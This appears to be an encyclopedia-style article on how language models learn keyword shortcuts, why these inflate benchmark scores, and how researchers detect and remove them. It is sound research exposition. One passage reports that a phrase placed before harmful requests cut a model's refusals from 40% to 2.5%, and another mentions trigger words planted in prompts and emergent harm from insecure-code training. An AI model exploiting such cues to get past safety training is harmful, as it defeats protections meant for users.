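# Keyword Shortcuts in Large Language Models and the Scores They Inflate

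## What a keyword shortcut is and how it raises a score

A keyword shortcut is a way of getting test questions right by reacting to particular words in them. The term comes from research on language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which learn from large amounts of text. Researchers compare these programs on benchmarks, which are fixed collections of test items. Each item has a label, the answer or mark recorded as correct. A model's score is usually the percentage of items where its answer matches the label, and people read that score as a measure of some ability, such as following an argument.

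That reading fails if the wording of the items reveals the labels. Suppose that most of the false statements in a true/false geography test happen to contain the word "never". Here "never" is a keyword cue, a word or phrase whose presence predicts the right answer but doesn't guarantee it, since some true statements also contain "never". A model that answers "false" whenever the word appears could score well without any knowledge of geography. It uses a shortcut, a decision rule that gives right answers on a test without using the ability that the test's makers wanted to measure.

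Some tasks, such as summarizing a text or commenting on a student essay, have no single right answer. A benchmark for such a task has an expected output, which can be a reference answer, reference feedback or a list of required points. A person or a program scores each response against that expected output.

### From a horse to BERT

The classic example of a shortcut is Clever Hans, a horse that appeared to do arithmetic in front of German crowds in the early 1900s by tapping out answers with a hoof. A commission looked for trickery by his owner, the mathematics teacher Wilhelm von Osten, in 1904 and found none. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then varied whether Hans could see the person asking the question. Hans got 50 of 56 answers right when he could see the questioner, but only 2 of 35 when he could not. He had been reacting to a slight change in the questioner's posture at the correct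 tap, which von Osten did not know he was making. In *Leaving the Barn Door Open for Clever Hans*, Pacchiardi, Cheke and colleagues (2024) treat the same problem in AI benchmarks as a failure of internal validity, meaning that something other than the tested capability can explain the result.

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, define shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more demanding conditions. In a toy example, they trained a small neural network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but fell to random guessing when the researchers moved the shapes, because it had learned where the shapes were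 and not what they looked like. An ordinary test would never have exposed this, because researchers commonly split one collection at random into a training part and a test part, so a cue in one part also appears in the other. Du, He and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcut Learning of Large Language Models in Natural Language Understanding*, list other names for the same behaviour, among them "superficial correlations" and "right for wrong reasons".

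Two findings, from 2018 and 2019, made the problem clear to language researchers. The first concerns SNLI, a large dataset for natural language inference. Each item has two sentences, and the task is to decide whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or might or might not be true given the first. The second sentence alone should not be enough to decide. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple text classifier on only the second sentences. It labelled 67.0% of the test items correctly, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common label. Paid crowd workers had written the second sentences to fit a given label. When they needed a contradiction, they often used "nobody" or "no", or wrote that someone was sleeping, which contradicts almost any activity. *Hypothesis Only Baselines in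 Natural Language Inference* (2018) reports the same kind of result for six of ten datasets.

Even if a classifier can use a cue, a full model may not. To check, Gururangan and colleagues gave three strong models of the time both sentences and split the test items by whether the one-sentence classifier had got them right. The best model scored 86.5% overall, 93.4% on the items the classifier got right and 72.7% on the rest. This gap is consistent with heavy reliance on the cues but doesn't measure it precisely. In many of the remaining items the cues point to the wrong label, so 72.7% may understate the model's ability, while 86.5% overstates it.

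A second finding comes from the Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task. Each item gives a claim, a reason for it, and two candidate warrants, the unstated assumptions that would connect the reason to a conclusion. In one item, the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly, and the reason is that people can choose not to use it. The right warrant is that other search engines don't redirect to Google; the wrong one is that they all do. *The Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task* (2017), the paper describing the dataset, concludes that the task could not be solved by looking at which words occur. Yet BERT, a language model from 2018, reached 77% in its best run, three points below the average for untrained people.

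Niven and Kao (2019), in *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, found that picking the warrant with "not" in it is right 61% of the time, and that this rule applies to 64% of the items. When they hid the claim and the reason, leaving no argument to understand, BERT still reached 71%. They then added a mirror image of every item, with the claim negated and the other warrant now correct. A rule that looks only at the warrants picks the same one both times, so it gets exactly one of the two right and scores 50%. On this balanced set, BERT's best run scored 53%, and its mean and median were 50%.

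In the test portion of the original data, the cue "not" was right just 52% of the time, so most of BERT's advantage there must have come from many weaker cues. Niven and Kao found others in common words such as "is" and "do". Balancing the data seems to have neutralized these too. *Statistically Profiling Biases in Natural Language Reasoning Datasets and Models* (2021), an independent search for cues, found only one very weak cue in the balanced set. Niven and Kao conclude that BERT had learned nothing about argument comprehension. That looks right for that model trained on that data (1,210 items), but it doesn't show what the same model might have learned from data without the cues.

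### The arithmetic of an inflated score

Take the geography test again, with invented numbers. A model knows the answer to 40% of the statements. On the other 60% it follows the cue, which is right 80% of the time. Its score is

0.4 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.88, or 88%.

Now rewrite the test so that "never" turns up equally often in true and in false statements. The model still knows its 40%, but on the rest the cue is no better than a coin:

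0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.70, or 70%.

The missing 18 points are score inflation, the part of a score that disappears when the cue no longer predicts the label. If a model knows the answers to a share *k* of the items, the cue is right with probability *p*, and a blind guess is right with probability *c*, then the inflation is (1 − *k*)(*p* − *c*). Inflation is therefore largest for models that know least, and with the same cue, a model that knew 90% of the answers would gain only 3 points.

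This can reverse a ranking. A second model that reliably judges 60% of the statements correctly and guesses between the two answers at random for the rest scores 80% on either version of the test. That is below the first model's 88% on the original version but ten points above its score on the balanced one.

The usual correction for guessing doesn't help either. It counts 50% as zero and stretches the rest of the scale, so 70% becomes 40%, the share the model knows. But it turns 88% into 76%, well above that share.

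The sum assumes that knowledge and cue are independent, so that the cue is right on 80% of the statements the model does not know, as it is on the whole test. That may not be true. In a test of 100 statements, the model knows 40 and the cue is right on 80. If the 40 are all among those 80, the cue is right on only 40 of the remaining 60, so the score is 80% and the inflation is 10 points. If the 40 instead include all 20 on which the cue is wrong, the cue is right on all of the remaining 60, so the score is 100% and the inflation is 30 points. Inflation can range from 10 to 30 points with the same knowledge and the same cue, so it is better to measure it on a rebalanced test than to calculate it from the cue's strength.

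### Where a cue can act

The cue can also appear in the expected output instead of the test item. Suppose a program scores feedback on an essay by its similarity to reference feedback that contains the phrase "thesis statement". A response that uses the phrase earns credit even if its advice is wrong for that essay.

The last place a shortcut can occur is the grader's own rule. Many graders are now large language models (LLM graders), and they can pick up cues as readily as the models they mark. *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which a grader judges whether a proposed solution to a mathematics problem is correct. The experimenters add an opinion at the end, such as "I think this solution is correct". The opinion doesn't change the mathematics, so a grader whose verdict changes with it is following the cue. The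 cue can distort the mark the grader gives. It can also distort the grader's own score if researchers rate the grader against marks that happen to correlate with the same words.

### Memorised answers are a different problem

A model can also score too high because it has seen the test. Benchmark items circulate online and end up in training text, and the model then reproduces the recorded answer. Researchers call this contamination. *Line Goes Up?* (2025) cites a study in which OpenAI's GPT-4 had learned five of seven common public datasets well enough to generate samples from them. According to work summarised in *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), models do better on public mathematics benchmarks than on equivalent ones kept private.

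A model can use a shortcut on any new question that contains the same cue, whereas a memorised answer helps only with the question it belongs to. The model can also learn the shortcut without having seen any test questions. *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (2025) describes a visual reasoning benchmark in which more than half of the counting questions have the answer "2". Training data from the same generator has the same regularity, so a model can learn from it to answer "2". Writing new questions therefore stops memorised answers from raising the score, but the shortcut still works if the new questions follow the old pattern.

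*Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (Talman and Chatzikyriakidis, 2026) uses this difference to tell the two apart. Earlier work had shown that models keep much of their accuracy on MNLI, a successor to SNLI, even when all the nouns are deleted. Either the models recognise the altered items, or the remaining words are enough to predict the label. The researchers built 368 new items from Wikipedia text that appeared after 1 September 2026, so none of their models could have seen it. Some items imitated MNLI's style, including its cues, and others avoided the best-known cues. With the nouns deleted, all eight models kept more of their above-chance accuracy on the MNLI-style items (50–75%) than on the others (37–57%). When the researchers kept only nouns and verbs, which removes words like "not", all seven models tested this way kept more on the items that avoided the cues.

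Memory cannot explain that pattern, since the models had nothing to remember. The exact percentages call for some caution because the two sets differed in other ways (the cue-free sentences were longer, for example) and a single volunteer had checked most items. The same models scored 93–98% on the intact cue-free items, so they could evidently draw the inferences without the cues, but could still fall back on them when they were present.

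Finding an item online is weak evidence that its score is inflated. In *BenchMarker*, Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026) checked twelve multiple-choice benchmarks separately for contamination and for shortcuts. Averaged over the benchmarks, models correctly answered 78% of the items found online and 76% of the others. In eight of the twelve, models did worse on the items found online.

### When a keyword is fair evidence

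Relying on a keyword isn't always cheating. A student who mentions chlorophyll in an answer on photosynthesis is more likely to understand the subject than one who doesn't, so a teacher is right to take the word into account. Relying on the word becomes a problem when the teacher gives the mark for it regardless of what the sentence around it claims.

Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, make the distinction precise with two probabilities. The probability of necessity is the chance that the right label would change if a different word replaced the keyword. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the keyword to an item that lacks it would produce the label. A director's name in a film review is low on both. Replacing Spielberg with someone else leaves the review as favourable as before. By contrast, the sentence "The differential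 will not grow" contradicts a text about a sum that compounds over time. Removing "not" removes the contradiction, so the word is necessary, but it is not sufficient, because many sentences containing "not" contradict nothing.

Researchers disagree about which correlations between words and labels are spurious. *Competency Problems* (2021) takes the strict view that no single word in a language understanding task should carry any information about the label, so all such correlations are spurious. In *Informativeness and Invariance*, Eisenstein (2022) responds with the example "the pizza was amazing". Both "pizza" and "amazing" may correlate with good reviews, but it is easy to imagine reviewers who dislike pizza and hard to imagine any who use "amazing" as a complaint. He also uses a toy grammar to show that the strict condition holds only if negation and praise are perfectly balanced, which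 they almost never are in real text. Eisenstein's view describes language more accurately. The strict view is still useful for flagging words to check, but someone who knows the task has to decide which of them are a threat.

The distinction also affects how one can test for a shortcut. A model should keep its answer when "Spielberg" is replaced with another name, but even a competent reader would change the answer when "not" is removed. To catch a model that relies on "not" alone, a tester has to keep the word and change the rest of the item so that the right answer is different.

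## How a model comes to rely on keywords

BERT learned to look for "not" from the argument task's training items, through the same procedure it would have used to learn anything else about them.

That procedure starts from labelled examples and from the model's parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine its output. For each example, the model gives a probability to every possible label. Training then changes the parameters, in many small steps, to lower the average error:

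average error = −(1/*N*) × Σ log *p*(label | text)

Here *N* is the number of examples, Σ is the sum over all of them, and *p* is the probability that the model gave to the recorded label. The formula does not account for why the model gave that probability, so a word that helps predict the label lowers the error whether the connection comes from the word's meaning or from a crowd worker's habit. Du and colleagues attribute shortcut learning largely to training with this objective on datasets full of such habits.

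### What one word is worth

Suppose a training set has 100 contradictions and 100 entailments (items whose second sentence follows from the first). "Not" occurs in 40 of the contradictions and 10 of the entailments. When the word appears, the label is contradiction 80% of the time, compared with 50% overall. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) expresses the strength of that association:

PMI(word, label) = log [ *p*(word, label) / (*p*(word) × *p*(label)) ]

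Of 200 items, 50 contain the word (0.25), 100 have the label (0.5), and 40 have both (0.2). The joint frequency divided by the product of the other two is 0.2 / (0.25 × 0.5) = 1.6, which means the label is 1.6 times as common among items with the word (0.8) as among all items (0.5). The pointwise mutual information (PMI) is log₂ 1.6, or about 0.68 bits. A PMI of zero would mean that the word gives no information about the label.

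PMI does not measure how useful a word is across the whole dataset. A word that occurs only once, in a contradiction, has a PMI of one bit, higher than that of "not", although it can help with only one example. When Gururangan and colleagues ranked the words of SNLI by PMI, they added 100 to the raw counts, which brings the values of rare words closer to zero.

Real cues can be stronger than the invented one. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (Román Jaimes, 2025) reports that the word pair "nobody is" occurs 1,784 times in SNLI, always in a contradiction, and that "is sleeping" occurs 3,737 times, 86% of them in contradictions. SNLI's three labels are about equally frequent, so these shares correspond to about 1.6 and 1.4 bits.

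A classifier whose only input is whether "not" is present shows how training makes a model rely on such an association. It starts by giving each label a probability of 0.5. Under the error formula above, each example that contains the word pushes the word's weight by the difference between the truth (1 for a contradiction, 0 for an entailment) and the predicted probability of a contradiction. The 40 contradictions push the weight up by 0.5 each and the 10 entailments push it down by 0.5 each, for a net upward push of 15. The pushes balance once the predicted probability reaches 0.8, because 40 × 0.2 = 10 × 0.8. By then the classifier answers "contradiction" when "not" is present and "entailment" when it is absent, and it gets 130 of the 200 items right.

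A full model does the same with thousands of words at once. Most words contribute little individually. In SNLI, for example, none of the five words that Gururangan and colleagues tied most closely to contradiction appears in more than 3.2% of the contradictions. Their one-sentence classifier's score came from many small pieces of evidence.

### Why easy features come first

A cue would do less harm if a model picked it up only after learning the task. In *Why Machine Reading Comprehension Models Learn Shortcuts?*, Lai, Zhang and colleagues (2021) used questions about short passages to test which a model learns first. They made a hard and an easy version of each item. For example, one question is "When did Luther graduate?", and the passage says that he received his master's degree in 1506. The hard version also mentions 1501, so the model has to recognise that graduating and receiving a degree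 are the same event. For the easy version, the researchers deleted the sentences with other dates, so a model can answer correctly just by matching "when" to a date.

BERT reached an F1 score of 90% on the easy training questions after 250 steps and on the hard ones after 350. F1 gives partial credit for answers that overlap with the right one. The easy questions also required less capacity. With most units in its last layer switched off, BERT could reach 91% on them using 96 units, but it needed 384 for the hard ones.

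These were separate training runs, so they show that the shortcut is easier to learn but not that it interferes with other learning. The researchers therefore also mixed the two versions. BiDAF, an older reading model, scored 69% on hard test questions after training only on hard ones, and 55% when nine in ten training questions were easy. Part of that drop may come from having a tenth as many hard questions to learn from. But the worked example gives reason to expect some interference. A contradiction containing "not" pushes on the parameters with a strength of 0.5 at the start, but only 0.2 once the model has learned the cue, so it then does less to teach the model how the two sentences relate.

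In *Which Shortcut Solution Do Question Answering Models Prefer to Learn?*, Shinoda, Sugawara and Aizawa (2022) compared two shortcuts directly. They trained BERT and its successor RoBERTa on two datasets of multiple-choice questions that either shortcut would answer correctly. One shortcut is to pick the option with the word most typical of right answers ("and", in one dataset). The other is to pick the option that shares the most words with the passage and question. The researchers then tested the models on questions where only one shortcut works. By the end of training, both models relied more on the keyword than on word overlap in both datasets.

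Early in training, however, the model relied more on overlap than on keywords. Shinoda and colleagues suggest that a model needs hundreds of steps to gather evidence about a word peculiar to one dataset, whereas the architecture may be able to detect overlap from the start. If so, how easy a feature is to learn depends on what the model can already compute, and the model does not always learn keywords first. They also found that the easier a shortcut was to learn, the fewer counterexamples it took to close the performance gap between questions where it works and questions where it fails.

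It is less clear whether models prefer patterns because they are simple. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper on the science of training, raise the possibility that models only favour patterns that are frequent in the data, and that frequent patterns tend to be simple. Frequency does matter. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) reports that, in experiments with photographs of birds, a cue is easier to learn the more strongly it correlates with the label. But frequency can't be the whole explanation, because in the experiment by Shinoda and colleagues both rules worked on every training question, and the models still preferred one of them.

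### Pretraining

A language model first learns from a huge collection of text, in a stage called pretraining. The objective is the one above, except that the "label" is the next word. Here too, the model learns simple statistics first. Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, tested a family of language models called Pythia on artificial text generated only from the frequencies of single words or word pairs. The models became better at predicting this text early in training, then worse as they learned more about real language.

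*Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) compared 1,418 snapshots of models with between 14 million and 12 billion parameters. Early in training, the probability a model gave a word most closely followed the word's overall frequency. Later it followed how often the word comes after the previous word, and then how often it comes after the previous few words. Word frequency, the frequency of these short sequences, and similarity in meaning to the context together explained up to 98% of the variation in the models' predictions.

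Favoring common words is reasonable, because they are more likely to come next. It becomes a shortcut when the model applies an association where it no longer holds. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2025), a study led from MIT, examines this problem in sentence patterns, meaning sequences of parts of speech such as adverb, verb, name, verb. The researchers suspected that models tie such patterns to subject areas.

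For a controlled test, they took facts from Wikipedia about places, people, organisations and creative works, such as which country a city is in. They gave each type of fact its own sentence pattern, with deliberately neutral wording along the lines of "X has an association with Y". Then they trained OLMo-2, an open model that had already been through pretraining, on 21,606 such sentences. At test time they asked for the same facts in the pattern the model had seen with that subject, or in one it had seen with another subject. They also varied the words. The largest version, with 13 billion parameters, gave these shares of correct answers:

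| Wording of the prompt | Pattern from the same subject | Pattern from another subject |
|---|---|---|
| As in training | 94% | 40% |
| Synonyms | 93% | 42% |
| Antonyms | 93% | 56% |
| Random words | 13% | 24% |
| Paraphrase with a new structure | 84% | 50% |

The drop from 94% to 40% shows that the model had linked the pattern to the subject. Smaller versions had similar drops. Replacing words with their opposites made almost no difference within a subject, so the model's answers depended little on what the sentence said about the two names. The pattern alone was not enough, though, since filling it with random words lowered the score to 13%. In the MIT news article *Researchers discover a shortcoming that makes LLMs less reliable*, Zewe goes further than these figures, writing that the models often answered correctly "even when the question was complete nonsense". A model did answer "France"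 to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", the best-known example, but this is not typical of the controlled results.

The experiment shows that more training can create such a link in a pretrained model. Ordinary text never matches one pattern to one subject so neatly, so the experiment doesn't show that pretraining also creates the link. Testing that directly would mean changing the pretraining data and training again. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that researchers rarely do this at realistic scale because of the cost.

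Shaib and colleagues also tested finished models on instructions from a public training collection. When the instruction to judge a tweet's sentiment was reworded with synonyms, OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 69% on patterns the researchers classed as familiar and 36% on the others. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick scored 33% on both. These figures are harder to interpret because the researchers didn't know what GPT-4o had trained on, so they counted a pattern as familiar if the model answered correctly with the original wording. Any model whose accuracy varies with phrasing will tend to do better on close variants of its "familiar" patterns, even if it has learned no link between a pattern and a subject. The researchers call the GPT-4o and Llama results speculative.

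The same associations may affect safety training. A 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model refused 40% of 1,000 harmful requests. It refused only 2.5% when a phrase typical of reasoning exercises came before each request, while a phrase from mathematics exercises raised refusals to 48%.

### Fine-tuning

After pretraining, developers usually train a model further on a smaller dataset for a particular purpose. Because this dataset is small and often comes from a single source, an accidental pattern can appear in most of its examples. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) deliberately created a keyword shortcut this way. It filtered a collection of restaurant reviews, keeping only positive ones that mention ambiance and negative ones that don't. A model trained on about 4,000 of these reviews learned to predict a positive rating whenever "ambiance" appeared.

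A model's score may barely change when it learns a shortcut. *Do Latent Tokens Think?* (2025) reports an experiment with multiple-choice exam questions in which option C was right 75% of the time in the training data. The cue here is the answer's position rather than its wording, but a model can learn it in the same way. Accuracy on new questions fell only slightly, but about 70% of the wrong answers were now C, up from about 30%.

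*Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) tested a wider range of cues on Llama 3 models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. In some datasets, the right answers always contained a certain word or a date. The planted pattern affected either 10% or 90% of the training data. The paper also compared fine-tuning models to imitate good answers with preference training, in which models learn from comparisons or ratings that mark some answers as better than others.

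Models trained to imitate good answers scored about 40–48% on questions about a document in several settings, while preference-trained models scored about 30–34%. In arithmetic, the preference-trained models did better. Raising the share of planted data to 90% often lowered accuracy, but sometimes left it unchanged or raised it. All 162 models had seen at least some planted data, so the study doesn't show how they would have done without any. It also measured accuracy, not whether a model followed the cue, and the position experiment shows how much the two can differ.

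Rewards can also teach a model to rely on cues. *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) notes that in preference training, a model that scores answers often favours longer ones even when they are no more helpful. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) describes a similar problem in AI agents that can use tools such as a search engine. If training rewards only the final answer, it doesn't check whether the agent had a good reason to use the tool, so the agent can learn to react to an irrelevant cue in the question.

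### Examples in the prompt

A model can pick up a cue without any change to its parameters. Users often put a few solved examples in the prompt, the text they give the model, and the model follows the pattern in them. If a particular word signals the answer in those examples, the model may rely on that word when it answers a new question.

Tang, Kong and colleagues (2023) showed this in *Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners* by planting words called triggers. A typical prompt had four reviews labelled positive or negative. The researchers added a trigger, such as the word "movie" or the sentence "This is a shortcut.", to the examples with one of the labels. They then added the same trigger to test reviews with the other label. A model that judged the reviews by their content would have ignored the trigger.

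When the trigger was the word "movie", the accuracy of GPT-2-large on one set of film reviews fell from 63% to 22%, far below guessing. On another set, the accuracy of OPT-13B, the largest model tested, fell from 96% to 75% with the word and to 62% with the trigger sentence. When only the prompt contained the trigger, accuracy on ordinary reviews changed by less than five points in every case but one, where it rose by about six, so the trigger had not made the examples less useful. In prompts with eight examples, a trigger in one example lowered accuracy more than a trigger in four.

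Tang and colleagues' results only partly support their conclusion that larger models follow triggers more. On one set of film reviews, the word trigger lowered the scores of the four OPT models by 6, 1, 9 and 21 points, from smallest to largest. But on product reviews with the sentence trigger, the largest model lost the least. The losses also did not grow with size among the OPT models when the task was to extract a name or a date from a sentence. For models like BERT, which learn a task through fine-tuning, Du and colleagues report that larger versions depend less on cues. Perhaps a larger model is better at picking up any pattern in a prompt, including an unwanted one, but Tang and colleagues' experiment can't establish that.

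GPT-2 and OPT date from 2019 and 2022, so the percentages are no guide to current systems. Shortcut Suite, a later collection of tests, covers newer models. *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning* (Jiao, Wang and Hu, 2026) reports a related weakness. Models had to infer a rule from examples, and their performance fell substantially when a single example followed a wrong rule. The researchers could detect both the right and the wrong rule in the models' middle layers, while a preference for one answer emerged only in the late layers. Switching off a few components that they had linked to the errors improved performance by more than 10%. Because the study used a false rule rather than a misleading keyword, it supports Tang and colleagues only on the general point that one bad example can outweigh several good ones.

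### Training a model to discount a cue

Deleting the examples that contain the cue can create a new shortcut. Gururangan and colleagues point out that removing all contradictions containing "no" leaves the word mainly in the other classes, so it becomes a cue for those. In the worked example, deleting the 40 contradictions with "not" would leave only the 10 entailments that contain it, and "not" would then predict entailment every time.

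Reweighting keeps all the examples but makes some count for more. Each example gets the weight

*p*(word) × *p*(label) / *p*(word, label),

which is the ratio inside the PMI formula turned upside down. A contradiction with "not" then counts as 0.625 of an example and an entailment with "not" as 2.5. The 40 contradictions and the 10 entailments now both add up to 25, and their pushes on the word's weight cancel out at a predicted probability of 0.5. "Not" by itself no longer lowers the error.

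Using a bias-only model is another way to achieve the same balance. The developer first trains a small model that receives only the cue, so it assigns contradiction a probability of 0.8 when "not" is present. While the main model trains, the developer multiplies its probabilities by those of the small model, rescales them to add up to 1, and calculates the error from the result. Even if the main model has learned nothing and assigns contradiction 0.5, the combined probability is 0.8. The main model can't reduce the error further using the word alone, so it has to learn when "not" contradicts the first sentence. After training, the developer discards the small model.

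With both methods, a model that stops using the cue can score somewhat lower on an ordinary test, where the cue still predicts the label. More importantly, both depend on knowing the cue. Reweighting requires a count of how often the cue occurs with each label. A bias-only model needs an input that contains the cue but not enough information to do the task properly. For SNLI, a developer can use the second sentence as that input without listing any words, but only because that sentence alone clearly should not determine the answer.

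Román Jaimes built new training data from 14,631 SNLI items containing strong detected cues. He had a language model rewrite the first sentence of each item so that the label changed, and kept the second sentence, which contained the cue. After further training on these pairs of original and rewritten items, along with ordinary items, a small model got both items right in 81.0% of test pairs, up from 63.5%. Its accuracy on ordinary SNLI items was 88.4%, a point below the original model's. He built the test pairs the same way, using ten of the strongest cues, so the gain may not extend to cues that his search missed.

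Other researchers try to find the cue automatically. In *UNMASK* (2026), a language model reads training texts without their labels and proposes surface patterns that shouldn't matter to the task. Each proposal includes short code that checks any text for the pattern, so the later steps don't depend on the language model's judgment. Yang and Dziugaite (2023), in *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias*, use the fact that models learn easy features first. Early in training, a model's outputs already separate the examples that share a cue, so their method groups examples by those outputs and then samples them more evenly. It beat earlier methods by up to 21.1% on the group of test examples where a model does worst.

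Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, look for the unwanted feature in the parameters instead. They fine-tune a model once, find the main direction in which its parameters moved, and then fine-tune the original model again while blocking movement in that direction. In one test, training on insecure code had made a model harmful in unrelated conversations. The method removed the harmful behaviour completely and kept 98% of what the model had learned about the task. In another test, it more than halved a political drift that came from training on financial advice. The method assumes that the unwanted feature pushes the parameters in one consistent direction, and more strongly than the task does. That is plausible for a tone or political slant that runs through a whole dataset, but less so for keyword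 cues like those in SNLI, which are numerous and mostly weak.

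## Benchmarks whose wording gives the answer away

Training a model to discount a cue leaves the cue in the benchmark, where it still raises other models' scores. Benchmark makers can check for such cues before publication, usually with a partial-input test, in which a classifier gets only a part of each item that should not be enough to answer it. If the classifier still does better than chance, the wording of that part gives information about the labels. An early test of this kind used the classifier that labelled SNLI items from the second sentence alone.

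### How a partial-input test works

The tester has to decide what information the classifier may use. In a test of truthfulness, the number of words in an answer is a safe choice, because nobody can tell whether a statement is true by counting its words. The full text is riskier, because a classifier built on a language model might recognise true statements using facts learned in training. Its success would then be no evidence against the benchmark.

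The classifier itself should be simple. A common choice is logistic regression, which gives each text a probability of being correct:

*p*(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*s*)), where *s* = β₀ + β₁*z*₁ + β₂*z*₂ + …

Each *z* is one feature, measured in standard deviations from its average, and each β is a weight that training adjusts. A positive weight on the number of negations means more negations make the classifier more likely to predict "correct". Because its only inputs are a few surface features, the classifier can't acquire the tested ability by accident, and its weights show which features it relies on.

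The tester then measures the classifier on texts outside its training data. The usual method is to divide the data into parts called folds, for example five, train on four and test on the fifth, and repeat until each fold has served as the test. Related texts have to stay in the same fold. If the correct answer to a question about watermelon seeds is in the training folds and the incorrect one is in the test fold, the test text is not really new, and a classifier that uses words could react to the topic instead of the style.

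The result also needs a fair comparison with chance, which accuracy alone may not give. In OpenBookQA, a set of school science questions, three of every four options are wrong, so a classifier that always answers "incorrect" is right 75% of the time. AUC, the probability that the classifier ranks a random correct answer above a random incorrect one, avoids this problem because it is 0.5 for a classifier with no information, however common each label is. To check whether a small excess over 0.5 could be luck, the tester can swap the labels at random within each pair, repeat the test thousands of times and count how often the AUC is at least as high as it was with the real labels.

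### Six features of TruthfulQA's answers

Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021), in *TruthfulQA*, collected 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a common misconception. They meant models to write their own answers, but many researchers came to use a multiple-choice version. Alex Turner (TurnTrout) and Mark Kurzeja, in *Gaming TruthfulQA* (2025), showed that a simple procedure could in theory get 79.6% of that version right without seeing the questions. Many wrong options were paraphrases of one another. Since only one option is right, two that mean the same thing must both be wrong, so discarding them or picking the odd one out often gives the right answer. The procedure they built got about two thirds of the questions right.

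TruthfulQA's makers responded with a new version that has one correct and one incorrect answer per question, similar in format and length where possible. *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA* reports that nearly all models scored higher on it than on the old version, and infers that the old version's extra options had not helped models much. The higher scores are weaker evidence for this than they look, because blind guessing also scores higher with two options than with five.

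Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026), in *Judging by the Cover*, audited the new version. It has 790 pairs, because 27 of the original questions lack a suitable incorrect answer. The researchers computed six surface features for each of the 1,580 answers and ignored the questions. A logistic regression with five folds labelled 68.9% of the answers correctly and had an AUC of 0.715. They then left out one feature at a time:

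| Feature left out | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.9% | 0.715 |
| Number of negations | 62.5% | 0.641 |
| Rate of hedging words ("often", "probably") | 68.0% | 0.707 |
| Number of words | 68.4% | 0.709 |
| Average word length | 68.8% | 0.690 |
| Share of distinct words | 68.9% | 0.718 |
| Whether the answer opens with a negation | 68.9% | 0.714 |

Negation matters most. "No" occurs in 195 correct answers and 49 incorrect ones, and "nothing" in 61 correct answers and no incorrect ones. According to the project page for *Judging by the Cover*, 25% of the true answers open with a negation, compared with 6% of the false ones. This difference is hard to see in the last row of the table because the count of negations still includes the opening word. Leaving out both negation features lowered the AUC to 0.592, which is still above chance, so the other features carry some information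 too.

Namjoo and colleagues point out that 68.9% is higher than the top score of 66.9% on one public TruthfulQA leaderboard in May 2026, but that the two numbers measure different things, since the models on the leaderboard had to answer the questions. The formula for score inflation gives a better estimate of the cue's effect on scores. By that formula, a cue that is right about 70% of the time would add 20 points to the score of a model that would otherwise guess at random. This estimate is rough because the classifier judged each answer separately, while a model taking the test compares two.

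The researchers also caution against treating every negation as a flaw. The questions are about misconceptions, so the correct answer is often that nothing happens or that there is no such thing. Someone who knew where the questions came from would be right to lean towards "no". Still, a model can lean towards "no" without knowing anything about the particular myth, and people take the score to measure that knowledge.

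### The same audit on other benchmarks

Namjoo and colleagues applied the six features to 13 more benchmarks. The worst was HaluEval QA, which contains correct answers and invented ("hallucinated") ones. The classifier reached an AUC of 0.973 and an accuracy of 94.4% on it. The invented answers average 11.2 words and the correct ones 2.3. Without word count, word length and the share of distinct words, the AUC drops to 0.544. A later benchmark, HaluBench, took 10,000 of its 14,900 test items from HaluEval QA, labels included, and the classifier has an AUC of 0.971 on those items.

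MedHallu, a medical benchmark whose false answers come from a language model, has an AUC of 0.821. Word count alone gives 0.710, so length is only part of the cue. The AUCs for the other benchmarks range from 0.641 for MNLI to 0.500 for RTE, a small inference dataset. OpenBookQA, where accuracy was 75%, has an AUC of just 0.542.

SNLI's AUC is only 0.591, although its second sentences reveal a good deal about the label. Its cues include words such as "sleeping", which none of the six features captures. A low AUC in this audit therefore means only that these six features are weak predictors, since other wording may still predict the label well.

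A model trained on a benchmark with a length cue can fail on other data. In *When Benchmarks Mislead*, Haroon (2026) trained a model on a collection of Urdu news in which fake articles average 117 words and real ones average 35, then tested it on a second collection in which both kinds average 160 to 170 words. The model labeled 99.7% of the second collection fake, although only half of it was. Training on the second collection and testing on the first worked much better, so the change of source alone does not explain the failure.

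### Cues in the question

Many benchmarks offer the same options for every item, such as "yes" and "no", so any cue must be elsewhere in the item. In 2024, Pacchiardi and colleagues examined 19 such benchmarks, with tasks ranging from moral judgment to legal reasoning. They trained logistic regression classifiers on 13 sets of features. Most sets used the frequency of each word, or of each word and each pair of neighbouring words, while one used measures of readability and vocabulary. For each benchmark, they chose the best classifier on one part of the data and tested it on another.

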